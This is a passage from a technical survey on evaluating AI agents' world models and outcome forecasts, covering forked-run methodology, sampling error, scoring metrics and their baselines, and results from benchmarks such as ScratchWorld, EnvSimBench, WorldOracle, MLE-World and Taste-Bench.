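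Those values hold only for that agent. If the continuation policy were a fixed rule that always runs the repair script next, C, which only reads a log file, would lead to the same repair one step later. Its value would then be 0.8, equal to A's, provided the delay does no harm. Under a rule that stops immediately, C would be worth 0, because nobody would have repaired the database. A predictor that answers 0.6 for C is therefore right for the original agent and wrong under either rule, even though the history and the action are the same. The evaluator has to state the continuation policy, or at least show the predictor enough of the agent's behaviour to infer it.

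Some actions determine the outcome regardless of which policy continues from them. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent must focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Gao and colleagues found that none of 24 continuations succeeded after the agent focused on air, which it can't put in a box, while 19 of 24 succeeded after it went to the hallway. A better agent might succeed more often after going to the hallway, but it would still fail after focusing on air.

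The original agent is the natural choice to continue from the fork if the question is what that agent would achieve. Using a stronger agent tests whether the situation can still be rescued. The policy also depends on how the model's outputs are chosen. Yuan and colleagues had their model always choose its most probable output, so one continuation per alternative was enough as long as the environment was deterministic. But with this method, an action that leads to success 60% of the time under normal sampling scores either 0 or 1.

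An evaluator might also replay the logged actions after the changed one. This isolates the direct effect of the change, but the later actions may no longer make sense. For example, if the agent in the logged run ran a repair script and then checked its results, those checks will be pointless in a branch where the agent only read a log file.

Whichever policy continues the branches, the evaluator should also rerun it after the logged action instead of comparing new branches with the single logged result. Mahale shows why with an artificial four-step run. The first and third steps have no effect. The second retrieves 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the fourth copies that value 90% of the time and returns the opposite value otherwise. The final score is the average of these two values. In the logged run, both are 1, so the score is 1.

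Changing the irrelevant first step and rerunning everything after it gives an average score of 0.5, and so does resampling the decisive second step. Compared with the logged score of 1, both steps appear to matter equally. Running fresh continuations from each possible action shows the difference between them. Either action at the first step averages 0.5, while at the second step retrieving a 1 averages 0.95 and retrieving a 0 averages 0.05. Mahale's own remedy is to reuse the logged run's later randomness, which correctly gives irrelevant steps an effect of zero. But in this example it also gives the decisive step an effect of zero in about one run in ten, when the fourth step happens to do the opposite of the second and the two changes cancel.

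### How many continuations a branch needs

Fresh continuations bring sampling error. If an action succeeds with probability p, the success rate observed in n independent continuations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two actions, the squared standard errors add up. With ten continuations each, the database example gives

A against B: √(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) = 0.2

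A against C: √(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10) = 0.2

The observed difference between A and B is 0.4, or two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that A is better. The difference between A and C is 0.2, only one standard error. If A's true rate is 80% and C's is 60%, then with ten continuations of each, C will come out ahead about one time in ten and tie with A about one time in eight.

The evaluator needs 40 continuations of each action to bring the standard error of the difference between A and C down to 0.1, so that a difference of 0.2 equals two standard errors. Even then, if the true difference is 0.2, the observed difference will fall below 0.2 about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about 80 continuations of each action. That makes 240 continuations for all three actions, which requires replaying 2,640 actions if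 the evaluator has no snapshot.

Small samples also limit the score that a perfect predictor can reach. At randomly chosen points in ALFWorld, Gao and colleagues estimated each action's chance of success from three continuations. Of the 195 pairs of actions whose estimates differed, only 12 had one action that succeeded in all three continuations and another that failed in all three. If two actions have true success rates of 60% and 40%, and their observed rates over three continuations differ, the better action will have the higher observed rate only about 75% of the time. A predictor that always picked the better action would therefore be marked wrong in about a quarter of these comparisons.

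The compute needed for forking depends heavily on the task. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li and colleagues ran up to four forks per training run with one continuation each, which raised total GPU time from 188 to 321 hours. In each round of WM-PPO, the agent plays 64 full runs and 192 branches. Because the branches start halfway through a run on average, they add about as many new steps as 96 full runs, and replaying their earlier steps adds about as many again. Post-training takes far more compute. The AIME 2025 fork in the study by Lim and colleagues had 4 hours and 56 minutes left on four GPUs, so 80 continuations of a single action would take nearly 1,600 GPU-hours if each used all the remaining time.

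How to allocate a limited number of continuations depends on the claim being tested. Establishing that A is better than C at one step requires concentrating the continuations there, while spreading them across forks is usually better for estimating a predictor's average performance. For example, 240 continuations could cover one fork with 80 for each of three actions, or eight forks with ten per action. Using eight forks would leave each comparison uncertain but show much more about how the predictor's performance varies between situations.

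## Predicting the system state

Once the branches have run, the evaluator can compare each predicted state with the real one. The predictor may have to produce the full observation, such as everything a terminal shows after a command, or only the values of selected variables, such as the 100 fields in the database example. It may instead have to list only what changes, in which case the evaluator counts everything else as predicted to stay the same.

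A full observation requires no access to the environment's internals, but it omits hidden state and may include unpredictable details such as adverts. Selected variables can include hidden state, but only the parts the evaluator thought to record. A list of changes focuses on what the action did. The evaluator can also work out the changes from a full set of predicted values, so the choice of score matters more than the format of the answer.

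### The copy baseline

Exact match gives credit only if the whole prediction is right. Field accuracy is the share of fields with the right value. F1 on changes combines precision, the share of predicted changes that really happened, with recall, the share of real changes that the predictor listed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the database example, action A changes 3 of the 100 fields. Four possible predictions for A would score as follows:

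| Prediction for action A | Exact match | Field accuracy | F1 on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes (the copy baseline) | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Two of the three changes, plus one false change | 0 | 98% | 0.67 |
| The right three fields, all with wrong new values | 0 | 97% | 0, or 1 if naming the field is enough |
| All three changes | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The copy baseline gets 97% of the fields right without using the action. The second prediction captures most of what A does, but its field accuracy is only one point higher, at 98%, because it gets 96 of the 97 unchanged fields and two of the three changed ones right. Its precision and recall are both two thirds, so its F1 is 0.67, compared with 0 for copying.

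F1 doesn't work for action C because C makes no changes for the predictor to find. For such cases, the evaluator needs to measure separately how often the predictor correctly lists no change. Otherwise, a predictor could invent changes for C without lowering its score. F1 also counts every change equally, so a predictor can earn credit for routine side effects, such as a new "last modified" time, while missing the record that the action deleted.

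Exact match has the opposite fault of giving a nearly correct prediction the same score as nonsense. It also gives copying a high score if most of the tested actions change nothing. If 80 of 100 forks were like C, the copy baseline would score 80%.

Some researchers therefore report several scores together. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that forms rules about its environment and tests them before relying on them. The paper scored the agent's predictions on 1,500 held-out transitions each from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, using F1 on state changes, exact match, word overlap, and whether the agent could tell if an action would work. The agent led on the first three measures in both environments. On ScienceWorld, another system, WorldEvolver, was better at telling whether an action would work but worse at predicting what the action would change.

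One ALFWorld run shows why both abilities matter. An agent holding a mug tried to cool it with a fridge on the other side of the kitchen. A version without learned rules predicted that the mug would cool, but nothing happened. EvoBelief predicted no effect, moved to the fridge first and completed the task.

### ScratchWorld

*SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) is a benchmark designed around the copy problem. Its environments are programs in Scratch, a visual language in which people make games and animations by stacking blocks. A running Scratch project has plenty of hidden state, such as variables and messages between its characters, and behaves the same way every time once the evaluator fixes the random numbers and clock readings. Lin ran each project on a fixed schedule of actions, logged every change, and kept a test item only if a second replay reproduced its answer exactly. This produced 892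 items, some from real users' projects and some from ten families of synthetic programs, each built around one mechanism such as collisions or delayed effects.

In one example, the player catches falling apples in a basket. The basket is at position 208, and pressing the right arrow would move it 40 steps to 248, but the edge of the stage stops it at 240. There it touches an apple, which disappears. The score rises from 7 to 8 and a penguin changes costume. Six of the 496 fields change, so copying the previous state gets about 98.8% of all fields right. A predictor that has learned only that the arrow adds 40 will answer 248. It also gets about 98.8% of the fields right, and its F1 is 28.6% if it only has to identify which fields change. Lin's main score also requires the correct new values, so this predictor scores 0.

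Lin gave seven language models the current state and the action but not the program. The table shows the three strongest on one-step changes and a baseline that always predicts "no change". The counterfactual columns come from a separate task.

| Predictor | One step: F1 on changes | One step: no-change cases right | Counterfactual: F1 on changes | Counterfactual: no-change cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
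| Opus-5 | 30.0% | 94% | 34.3% | 85.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.3% | 46% | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 14.0% | 80% | 33.7% | 81.1% |
| Always "no change" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The other four models scored 5% or less on one-step changes. These figures are rough, because only 17 of the synthetic one-step items involved a change. On 72 such items from real projects, no model predicted any new value correctly.

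Models can't see the rules in this condition, so even an ideal predictor could only guess what an unfamiliar program does when someone presses a key, and 100% is not a fair target. When Lin added the full program to the prompt, every model improved on the synthetic items, by between 22.3 and 51.7 points, and GPT-5.6-Sol moved from third place to first with 55.4%. Running the program would have given 100%, so the remaining errors came from models failing to work out what the code would do.

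ScratchWorld forks runs in its counterfactual task. Lin changed one thing in an execution, replayed it with the same random seed, and asked models to predict the resulting state. If the change replaces an action, the replay is a strict counterfactual branch. But Lin also changed starting values, positions and thresholds, so the scores don't only measure how well models predict the results of untried actions.

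The right answer was "no change" for 127 of the 160 counterfactual items, so a predictor that always gave that answer would be right 79% of the time. Change and no-change items were therefore scored separately. Models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.75 across the seven models. Kimi-K3 found the most changes but also predicted many that did not occur, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash got every no-change item right but scored only 19.7% on changes.

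A third task asked whether an event would occur and which chain of program steps would cause it. The event occurred in half of the 120 cases, but the seven models predicted it in only 12 of their 840 answers. Their accuracy was between 50% and 52.5%, about the same as always answering "no", and none gave a fully correct chain.

### Grading text, checking state

AgentWorldBench takes its logged turns from runs on nine established agent benchmarks, without forking the runs. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, these benchmarks cover terminals, software engineering, web search, tool servers, websites, Android phones and desktop computers, with screens converted to text. A language model grades each predicted observation against the real one on five dimensions, and the best scores were just under 59 out of 100.

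Rubric grading suits observations for which a correct prediction can be worded in different ways. In one software task, the agent's script runs out of memory, and the predictor has to write the resulting error message. A prediction with the right error and a wrong line number is far more useful than one in which the script succeeds, but exact match would mark both wrong. However, a rubric grader may reward plausible text that gets the one important value wrong. A grader given only the observation also can't check whether the predictor has the hidden state right.

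*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the visible text and the state disagree. It used 400 single steps from logged runs in 167 simulated tool environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. The predictor receives the complete current state, the agent's tool call and the tool's code, and must return the tool's message and a list of state changes. A program applies those changes to the old state, and the entire resulting state must match the real one. *EnvSimBench* does not fork runs either.

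On steps that changed three or more fields, four of the seven models predicted the message perfectly in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. An agent training in such a simulator would see nothing wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern when a tool call failed. It predicted the state correctly every time but matched only 15% of the messages, because it left out the structure around the text.

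All seven models matched the state on at least 97% of the steps where nothing changed. They matched it on 36% to 72% of steps with one changed field, and none matched it on more than 4% of steps with five changed fields. Their overall scores ranged from 32.5% to 42.3%. Always predicting no change would score 25%, since nothing changes in 100 of the 400 steps. A small model that the researchers trained for the task scored 45.3%.

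Some of the decline follows from the scoring rule, because every extra change is another chance to fail. If a model predicted each change correctly 72% of the time, independently of the others, it would get five out of five right about 19% of the time. The observed 4% is well below that, but some fields hold values the predictor cannot know, such as the exact time of execution, and a step that changes more fields is more likely to include one. The decline was also not steady. GLM-5 matched 14% of steps with three to six changes and 28% of those with seven to twelve, because many of the larger updates repeated one simple pattern. The researchers also ran these models without extended reasoning.

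Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, avoid both graders and whole-state matching. One part of their benchmark asks a model to predict how six simulated worlds will evolve. A predicted change counts only if it names the right field and gives the right new value, and a program computes the F1 without a language model as judge. The simulator can calculate the true answer to any question about what an action would lead to, including actions that the model could have taken earlier but didn't. Those questions make it a forked test, and because the worlds are deterministic there are no chance events to restore. Three of the models scored as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

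| Model | World left to itself | Until the next decision, given an action | Under a proposed plan | After a different past action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.392 | 0.494 | 0.143 | 0.323 |
| Qwen-3.8 Flash | 0.315 | 0.414 | 0.145 | 0.423 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.395 | 0.522 | 0.159 | 0.466 |

All three models did worst at predicting the results of a plan, which an agent would need to do before committing to one. The higher scores in the second column don't show that the models understood their actions, because the models received feedback between those predictions but not while the world ran by itself, and the targets included changes that would have happened without those actions. The questions about past actions may have been easier than those about plans because the models had already seen the logged continuation.

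The four benchmarks differ in what they can show about untried actions:

| Benchmark | Score | Does it fork runs? |
|---|---|---|
| ScratchWorld | F1 on changes, with the right value | Yes, in the counterfactual task |
| AgentWorldBench | Rubric grading by a language model | No, logged continuations only |
| EnvSimBench | Exact match of message and state | No, logged continuations only |
| World Agent, prediction part | F1 on changes, with the right value | Yes, for alternative past actions |

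### How errors grow with the horizon

To plan, an agent has to predict more than one step ahead. Lin gave the same seven models 200 items that asked for the state after 2 to 20 actions, with no feedback in between. Between the shortest and longest sequences, average field accuracy fell by 6.9 points, while accuracy on hidden fields fell by 14.2. After 20 actions, every model still got at least 88% of all fields right. In the apple game, a predictor that misses one catch will have the score wrong by one from then on, and will also start the next level at the wrong time. Field accuracy would barely fall, because most fields never change.

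A predictor can forecast several steps ahead recursively or directly. A recursive predictor forecasts one step and uses that forecast as the starting point for the next, so an early mistake affects the input to every later prediction. A direct predictor receives the whole sequence of actions and predicts only the final state. Its forecasts never become inputs, but it has to combine the effects of all the actions at once, and during training an error in the final state doesn't show which step caused it.

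In the design by Wang, Gao and colleagues, the model first writes a summary of the current state. It then lists the changes that each action will cause, all in a single pass, and ordinary code applies them in order. Facts not on these lists carry over automatically. For ten actions on the database, a recursive predictor would run ten times, a direct one would output the final values of the 100 fields, and this one would write ten short lists of changes.

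The researchers compared these approaches on held-out runs from ScienceWorld, CEO-Bench and Jericho, a collection of text adventure games. To keep the difficulty constant, they used the same target observation for longer forecasts and moved the starting point further back. A ten-step forecast of week 30 therefore has the same correct answer as a one-step forecast.

| Predictor | ScienceWorld, F1 on facts: 1 step → 10 steps | CEO-Bench, score out of 100: 1 week → 10 weeks | Jericho, error in game score: 1 step → 20 steps |
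|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 94.5 → 73.7 | 92.5 → 70.3 | 0.22 → 4.69 |
| Direct | 97.0 → 79.6 | 89.0 → 74.8 | 0.25 → 3.07 |
| Successive edits | 96.4 → 89.4 | 93.8 → 81.7 | 1.28 → 2.20 |

The successive-edits predictor was the most accurate at long range in all three environments. On Jericho, however, its error after one step was almost six times that of the recursive predictor, and it was the most accurate only from ten steps on.

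The ScienceWorld score counts every fact in the observation, not only those that changed. The CEO-Bench score measures how close four figures yᵢ (cash, subscribers, business customers' seats and open issues) are to their predictions ŷᵢ:

score = 1 − ¼ Σᵢ min(1, |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / max(100, |yᵢ|))

The researchers multiply this by 100 to get the score. The score penalises errors on small numbers lightly, so predicting 30 open issues when there are 20 loses only 2.5 points out of 100. It also favours copying over short horizons, since a company changes little in a week. Repeating the latest known figures scored 90.1 at one week, slightly above the direct predictor's 89.0, but only 59.2 at ten weeks. A longer horizon can therefore expose a predictor that does little more than copy.

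The edits account for about 3 points of the 5.5-point advantage on CEO-Bench, averaged over all horizons. Predicting directly from the history scored 81.9, and predicting directly from a written summary of the state, with further training, scored 83.5. Replacing the direct prediction with edits, under the same training rewards, raised the score to 86.6, and rewarding accurate intermediate states raised it to 87.4. Edits also did better in a smaller comparison on 500 ScienceWorld examples, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.625 when it wrote only the changes and 0.597 when it rewrote the whole state after every action.

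To see how a single error spreads, Wang, Gao and colleagues added a false fact to the summary of the company's state, that it was losing $5,000 a week. The score of a recursive predictor that works from the same kind of summary dropped by 11.1 points on average, and that of the edit-based one by 1.7. An irrelevant false fact had almost no effect on either. The researchers suggest that the recursive predictor carries the false fact from each forecast into the next. That can't be the whole explanation, because the drops were already 8.0 and 3.0 points at one week, when neither predictor had read any of its own forecasts. By ten weeks they were 12.0 and 0.1, so repeated feedback could explain at most the widening of the gap from 5 points to about 12.

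All of these horizon results come from logged continuations, not from the forked companies described earlier.

### Failed grasps that models show as successes

A log can also contain too few failures for a predictor to learn what failure looks like. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions with recordings of real robots. In one recording, a robot tries to pick up a piece of fruit, but its gripper closes on nothing. A model given the real starting image and the recorded movements generated a video in which the gripper lifts the fruit.

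WorldOracle has 335 recordings of two kinds of robot and of human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. The recordings with a human operator last about two minutes each, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them fail. The model being tested is given only the start and the actions. At the end of each attempt, a second model that can interpret images checks the predicted picture against written criteria based on the real one, such as whether the gripper is holding the green cup. A separate score measures whether the arm and the objects are in the right places. There are no forks, so each start has a known result for only one action sequence.

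These are the results for the AgiBot G2 robot under human control, out of 100:

| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full recording | Position, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 25.3 |

The arm is easier to predict than the object, because the actions specify the arm's movements, while what happens to the object depends on contact. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 97.0 for placing the arm correctly across three camera views but only 60.3 for outcomes. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Cosmos 3 had position scores of 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. A score that mostly measures the arm would therefore hide many failures to predict what the action achieved, much as field accuracy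 does for a database.

O'Shei attributes the false successes to training data. Robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, in which an object nearly always moves once a gripper closes around it. A model can fit such data well by learning that pattern and ignoring whether the gripper made contact. Hansen and Wang (2026) generalize this explanation in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, proposing that false predictions concentrate in situations the training data barely cover. They identify the averaging over actions described earlier as one type of error.

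Duan and colleagues tried to counter the bias by including failed or imperfect attempts, about 20% of the total, in their AgiBot training data. Models trained on these data still got many outcomes wrong, so this share was evidently not enough. But the models also differ in design and earlier training, and the researchers present their explanations as hypotheses. Some errors may come from the difficulty of predicting contact, or from mistakes that build up over two minutes of video.

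An evaluator can check for the bias by comparing against a success baseline, which predicts that every attempt succeeds. This baseline would be right every time on a log containing only successes, about 80% of the time on data like the training set, and about 60% on the test recordings. These figures aren't directly comparable with the outcome scores above, which give partial credit when an attempt meets some of its criteria. Scoring successful and failed attempts separately would make the baseline's bias obvious, since it would get every success right and every failure wrong.

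## Predicting rewards and success

A predictor can also forecast how a branch will end without describing the states along the way. The evaluator may ask for the probability of success, a numerical score (such as the accuracy of a model the agent is training), or only which of two branches will do better. Choosing between branches is the least demanding, since a predictor that is far too optimistic about both can still rank them correctly.

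### Scores and their baselines

The standard score for probabilities is the Brier loss. If fᵢ is the forecast for run i, and yᵢ is 1 when that run succeeds and 0 when it fails, then over N runs

Brier loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower loss is better, and zero is perfect. The expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, so exaggerating a forecast raises it. The trivial baseline always forecasts the overall success rate. In the database example, 18 of the 30 continuations succeeded, so the baseline forecasts 0.6 for every action, and its loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

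A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the branches it gives a 70% chance should succeed. The expected calibration error groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between the forecast and the success rate in each group. If 60% of all branches succeed, a constant forecast of 0.6 has a calibration error of zero, so good calibration alone doesn't show that a predictor can distinguish branches that succeed from those that fail.

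Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the predictor picks the better branch, and random guessing scores 50%. A related measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so any constant forecast scores 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the probabilities are accurate.

Four possible forecasters for the database show how the scores can disagree, if the success rates in the example are exact:

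| Forecast for A, B and C | Brier loss | Average calibration gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.240 | 0 points | None, all tied |
| 80%, 40%, 60% | 0.213 | 0 points | 3 of 3 |
| 70%, 50%, 60% | 0.220 | 7 points | 3 of 3 |
| 100%, 0%, 60% | 0.280 | 20 points | 3 of 3 |

The last forecaster ranks the actions perfectly but has a worse Brier loss than the constant, because it predicts the outcomes of A and B with certainty when neither is certain.

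*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives a real example of such disagreement. An agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, estimated its own chance of success on tasks where it succeeded about 7% of the time. Before training, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.518, close to chance, and a calibration error of 0.452. One trained version had an AUROC of 0.795 and a calibration error of 0.146. It was much better at ranking than a constant forecast of 7%, but worse at calibration, because the constant forecast would have had almost no calibration error.

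For numerical scores, an evaluator can report the average error or the share of predictions within some tolerance. The natural baselines are the typical score on that task and the score of the agent's previous attempt.

### The noise ceiling

The forecaster in the second row of the table knows every branch's true success rate and still has a loss of 0.213. For a branch with true success rate p, the expected loss of a forecast f is

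p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term comes from different outcomes among continuations that start with the same action, and only the second term depends on the forecast. The noise ceiling is the best score a perfect forecaster could expect, which for a loss is the lowest expected loss.

Here the loss is 0.240 for the constant forecast, which uses no information about the actions, and 0.213 for a forecast with full information about them. The forecaster in the third row has a loss of 0.220. That is only 8% below the constant's loss but three quarters of the possible improvement, so the raw losses understate how good the forecaster is.

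But an evaluator doesn't know the true rates, only the results of ten continuations per action. Chance makes observed rates more spread out than the true ones, so a floor computed from them is too low. Multiplying each observed p(1 − p) by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of continuations per branch, corrects this on average. With n = 10, the estimated floor rises from 0.213 to 0.237. On that estimate, a perfect forecaster would beat the constant by only 0.003, so ten continuations per action are too few to establish how much a forecaster could have improved on the constant. With a single run per branch, the evaluator can't estimate the floor, because the correction would divide by zero.

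Ranking accuracy also has a ceiling, because the better action sometimes has the worse outcome by chance. In this example, the perfect forecaster, which knows the exact rates, has an AUROC of only 0.69.

### Task, environment and agent

A good outcome forecast can draw on knowledge of how hard the task is, how the environment responds to actions, and how the agent continuing the trajectory behaves. A world model in the narrow sense includes only knowledge of the environment, which may contribute the least to the forecast's score.

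Suppose an evaluator pools two tasks, and every branch succeeds 90% of the time on one and 30% of the time on the other. A forecaster that always predicts the task's success rate gets a Brier loss of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.81. It uses no information about actions, yet both scores are better than those of the perfect forecaster for the database.

If the evaluator compares branches of the same task, a predictor gains no advantage from knowing how hard the task is. Comparing branches of the same fork also removes any advantage from knowing their shared history. Alternatively, the evaluator can score a baseline that sees only the task and measure how much a predictor improves on it.

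To test predictions about the environment separately from predictions about the agent, an evaluator can choose outcomes that no agent influences after the prediction, such as the result of a computer program that runs to the end by itself. To test predictions about the agent, the evaluator can keep the fork and the action fixed and change only the continuation policy. In the database example, the value of action C depends on which policy continues, so a predictor that receives a description of that policy but gives C the same forecast every time isn't using the description.

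### Forecasting from an unfinished run

Researchers studied how to predict agents' behavior before language-model agents became the main subject. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They then used a separate network to predict an agent's next five actions, or whether the agent would step on a marked square within five steps.

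One of the agents, MuZero, plans by searching through possible futures. The network predicted all five of MuZero's next actions correctly 40% of the time from the current position and action alone. Adding MuZero's plan to the input raised this to 87%. For agents without an explicit plan, adding their internal activations helped less. Chung and colleagues also tried simulating each agent in a learned world model. When they deliberately made that model inaccurate, action predictions from the simulation lost more accuracy than predictions from the agent's plans. A forecast that relies on simulating the agent needs a good model of the environment as well as the agent's policy.

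In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) predict whether a language-model agent's run will end in success or failure. They had three models attempt each task up to 50 times and kept only the tasks with both successes and failures. They computed AUROC separately for each task, so knowing that a task is easy can't raise the score. Their predictor, Precog-RM, turns a run's actions and observations into a list of numbers and checks whether that list is closer to the average for known successes or known failures on the same task.

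On complete runs, the predictor's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.95 for customer service and function-calling tasks. This is closer to grading than to forecasting, because the predictor is given everything except the grade. A version for unfinished runs made a prediction only once its confidence in success or failure passed a threshold. At a threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of customer service runs early and predicted the outcome correctly in 84% of them, so it was overconfident by at least six percentage points. It stopped 37% of function-calling runs early and was correct in 90% of them. Stopping early saved 20% of all steps in customer service and 16% in function calling.

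Runs of the same task share only their starting point. The results show that an unfinished run contains signs of how it will end, such as a mistake the agent has already made, but they don't show whether the predictor could compare two possible next actions.

The predictor did worst on AgentClinic, where an agent plays a doctor who questions a patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.87 on complete runs with the final diagnosis removed, and forecasts from unfinished runs were near chance. Gill and colleagues reran the cases without letting the agent order tests and found no confirmed drop in success for 62% to 83% of them, depending on the model. Much of the outcome depended on what the model already knew about medicine, which an observer can't see from the consultation. AgentClinic was the hardest of the three to predict even though the evaluation included only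 cases where the tests did matter.

Precog-RM's forecasts depend on which models produced its training runs. Its average AUROC was about 0.80 when it had trained on runs by one model other than the one being forecast, 0.84 with two other models, and 0.86 when the training data included the model being forecast. The tasks were the same throughout, so the difference comes from familiarity with the agent. Even for an unfamiliar model, the predictor received eight labelled runs of each task, which makes these results limited evidence of transfer to a new agent.

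*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) looked for the same dependence in calibration. The audit used 4,989 runs by ten agents on the same 500 software tasks, and each agent's runs were used to test a predictor trained only on other agents. The predictor stopped a run once its confidence in success or failure reached 95%. After a correction for each agent's overall success rate, calibration error typically differed between two agents unseen in training by only 2 points for forecasts of success and 4 points for forecasts of failure.

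Two errors were larger and persisted through every check on these tasks. Forecasts of success for GPT-5-mini were about 14 points too high, and forecasts of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too high, so Opus recovered more often than predicted. Averaging over agents would have hidden both errors. Cao could not reproduce either one on a second benchmark, where the predictor was never confident enough to forecast success, and they may be specific to the first.

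### Programs that start from the same state

Predicting the result of a machine-learning experiment doesn't require an agent to continue after the fork. An agent writes a program that trains a model, and the predictor forecasts the program's result before anyone runs it. All programs for a task start with the same files, software packages and time limit, so they branch from an identical state and the evaluator doesn't need a snapshot. That state is always the beginning of a run, so these tests don't cover forks in the middle of an agent's work.

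Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small language model on 497,056 executed programs for 17 machine-learning competitions. It predicts the type of error, if any, the text that the program prints, and its validation score, which is the score on data held back from training. They tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same competitions:

| Predictor | Printed output matches | Error type correct | Validation score within 5% |
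|---|---|---|---|
| Most common result for the task | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |
| Copy the result of the program it was edited from | 22.3% | 34.2% | 48.8% |
| Copy the result of the most similar program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |

(For a newly drafted program, which has no predecessor, the second baseline copies the most similar program.)

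Much of the success in predicting validation scores comes from knowing the task's usual scores. A baseline that predicts the task's median score without reading the program gets 55.2% of them nearly right. DeepSeek, which reads the program but has no record of earlier results, gets 18.6%. Predicting why a program crashes requires reading it, since a one-line change can produce a different error and copying another program's output rarely works. MLE-World's advantage over the copying baselines on printed output is therefore better evidence than its accuracy on validation scores that it has learned how programs behave.

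On three competitions absent from the model's training data, 53.3% of its outputs matched, compared with 42.1% of DeepSeek's. Unfamiliarity with the tasks must explain part of the drop from 77.9%, although the new competitions may also have been harder.

MLE-World identified the error type for every program with a syntax error, which is visible in the code, but for only 61.7% of programs that ran out of time or were interrupted. Some of those outcomes vary between runs. When identical programs had ended differently, Ko and colleagues kept one record of each outcome for training. A program that finished nine times and timed out once would appear as one success and one timeout, which would train the model to predict a 50% chance of success instead of 90%. The clean-up also removed about 154,000 duplicate executions, which could have been used to estimate how often reruns agree, and therefore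 the noise ceiling.

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict only which of two programs would do better. The 18,438 pairs came from 895 agent-written solutions to 26 tasks. For each pair, the model received the task description, both programs and a written report on the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always picks the more complex program. They also built and tested ForeAgent, an agent that uses such predictions to choose which candidate programs to run.

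DeepSeek scored 56.7% when given only the task description and code, and 56.8% when a report on unrelated data was added. The correct report raised its score to 61.3%, so DeepSeek was using facts about the particular dataset. Still, more than half of its advantage over guessing did not depend on those facts. Picking the best of five programs was harder, and the model succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

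Zheng and colleagues also provide a practical ceiling for accuracy. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores identified the one with the better score on the hidden test data only 72.2% of the time. The 61.5% achieved without running either program is therefore about halfway between guessing and running both. A predictor could still exceed 72.2% by identifying programs that will do well in validation but badly on new data.

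### Matching similar points in different runs

An agent's decision in the middle of a long task is harder to test because the options being compared have to start from the same situation. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws such decisions from existing logs, without restoring any runs. Its benchmark, Taste-Bench, has 502 questions from software engineering and machine-learning research. Each question gives the history up to a fork and describes two directions, and the model has to choose the better one.

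A language model finds forks in two ways. In the parallel construction, it reads a passing and a failing attempt at the same task and looks for the decision that separated them. In the detour construction, it reads a single run and looks for a direction that the agent took, abandoned after an observed failure, and replaced with one that worked.

One parallel question concerns a chat application that has to pass login settings to another component. The agent can copy the five required fields or pass on the whole block of settings it received. The attempt that copied the fields passed the hidden tests. The other attempt failed because the block also contained status information, and the tests required an exact match.

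Each model answered every question once with the options in each order, and got credit only if it was right both times. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, averaging 59.7% over the two fields. Pan and colleagues give 25% as the chance level, which is correct for a model that guesses independently each time. But a model that consistently followed an irrelevant cue, such as the length of the option, would be right both times on about half the questions, so the breakdown of answers is more informative than a comparison with 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the labelled direction both times on 292 questions, chose the other direction both times on 156, and changed its answer with the order on 54. Counting each presentation separately, it was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

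Another model rated how much of the future someone would need to see before the right choice became clear. It rated the history as sufficient for 377 of the 502 questions, so most of the benchmark tests whether a model can interpret the evidence it has. The 14 tested models did worst where they had to predict, averaging 21.0% when the answer depended on at least a completed test or further work, compared with 62.3% when a decisive fact was visible in the history.

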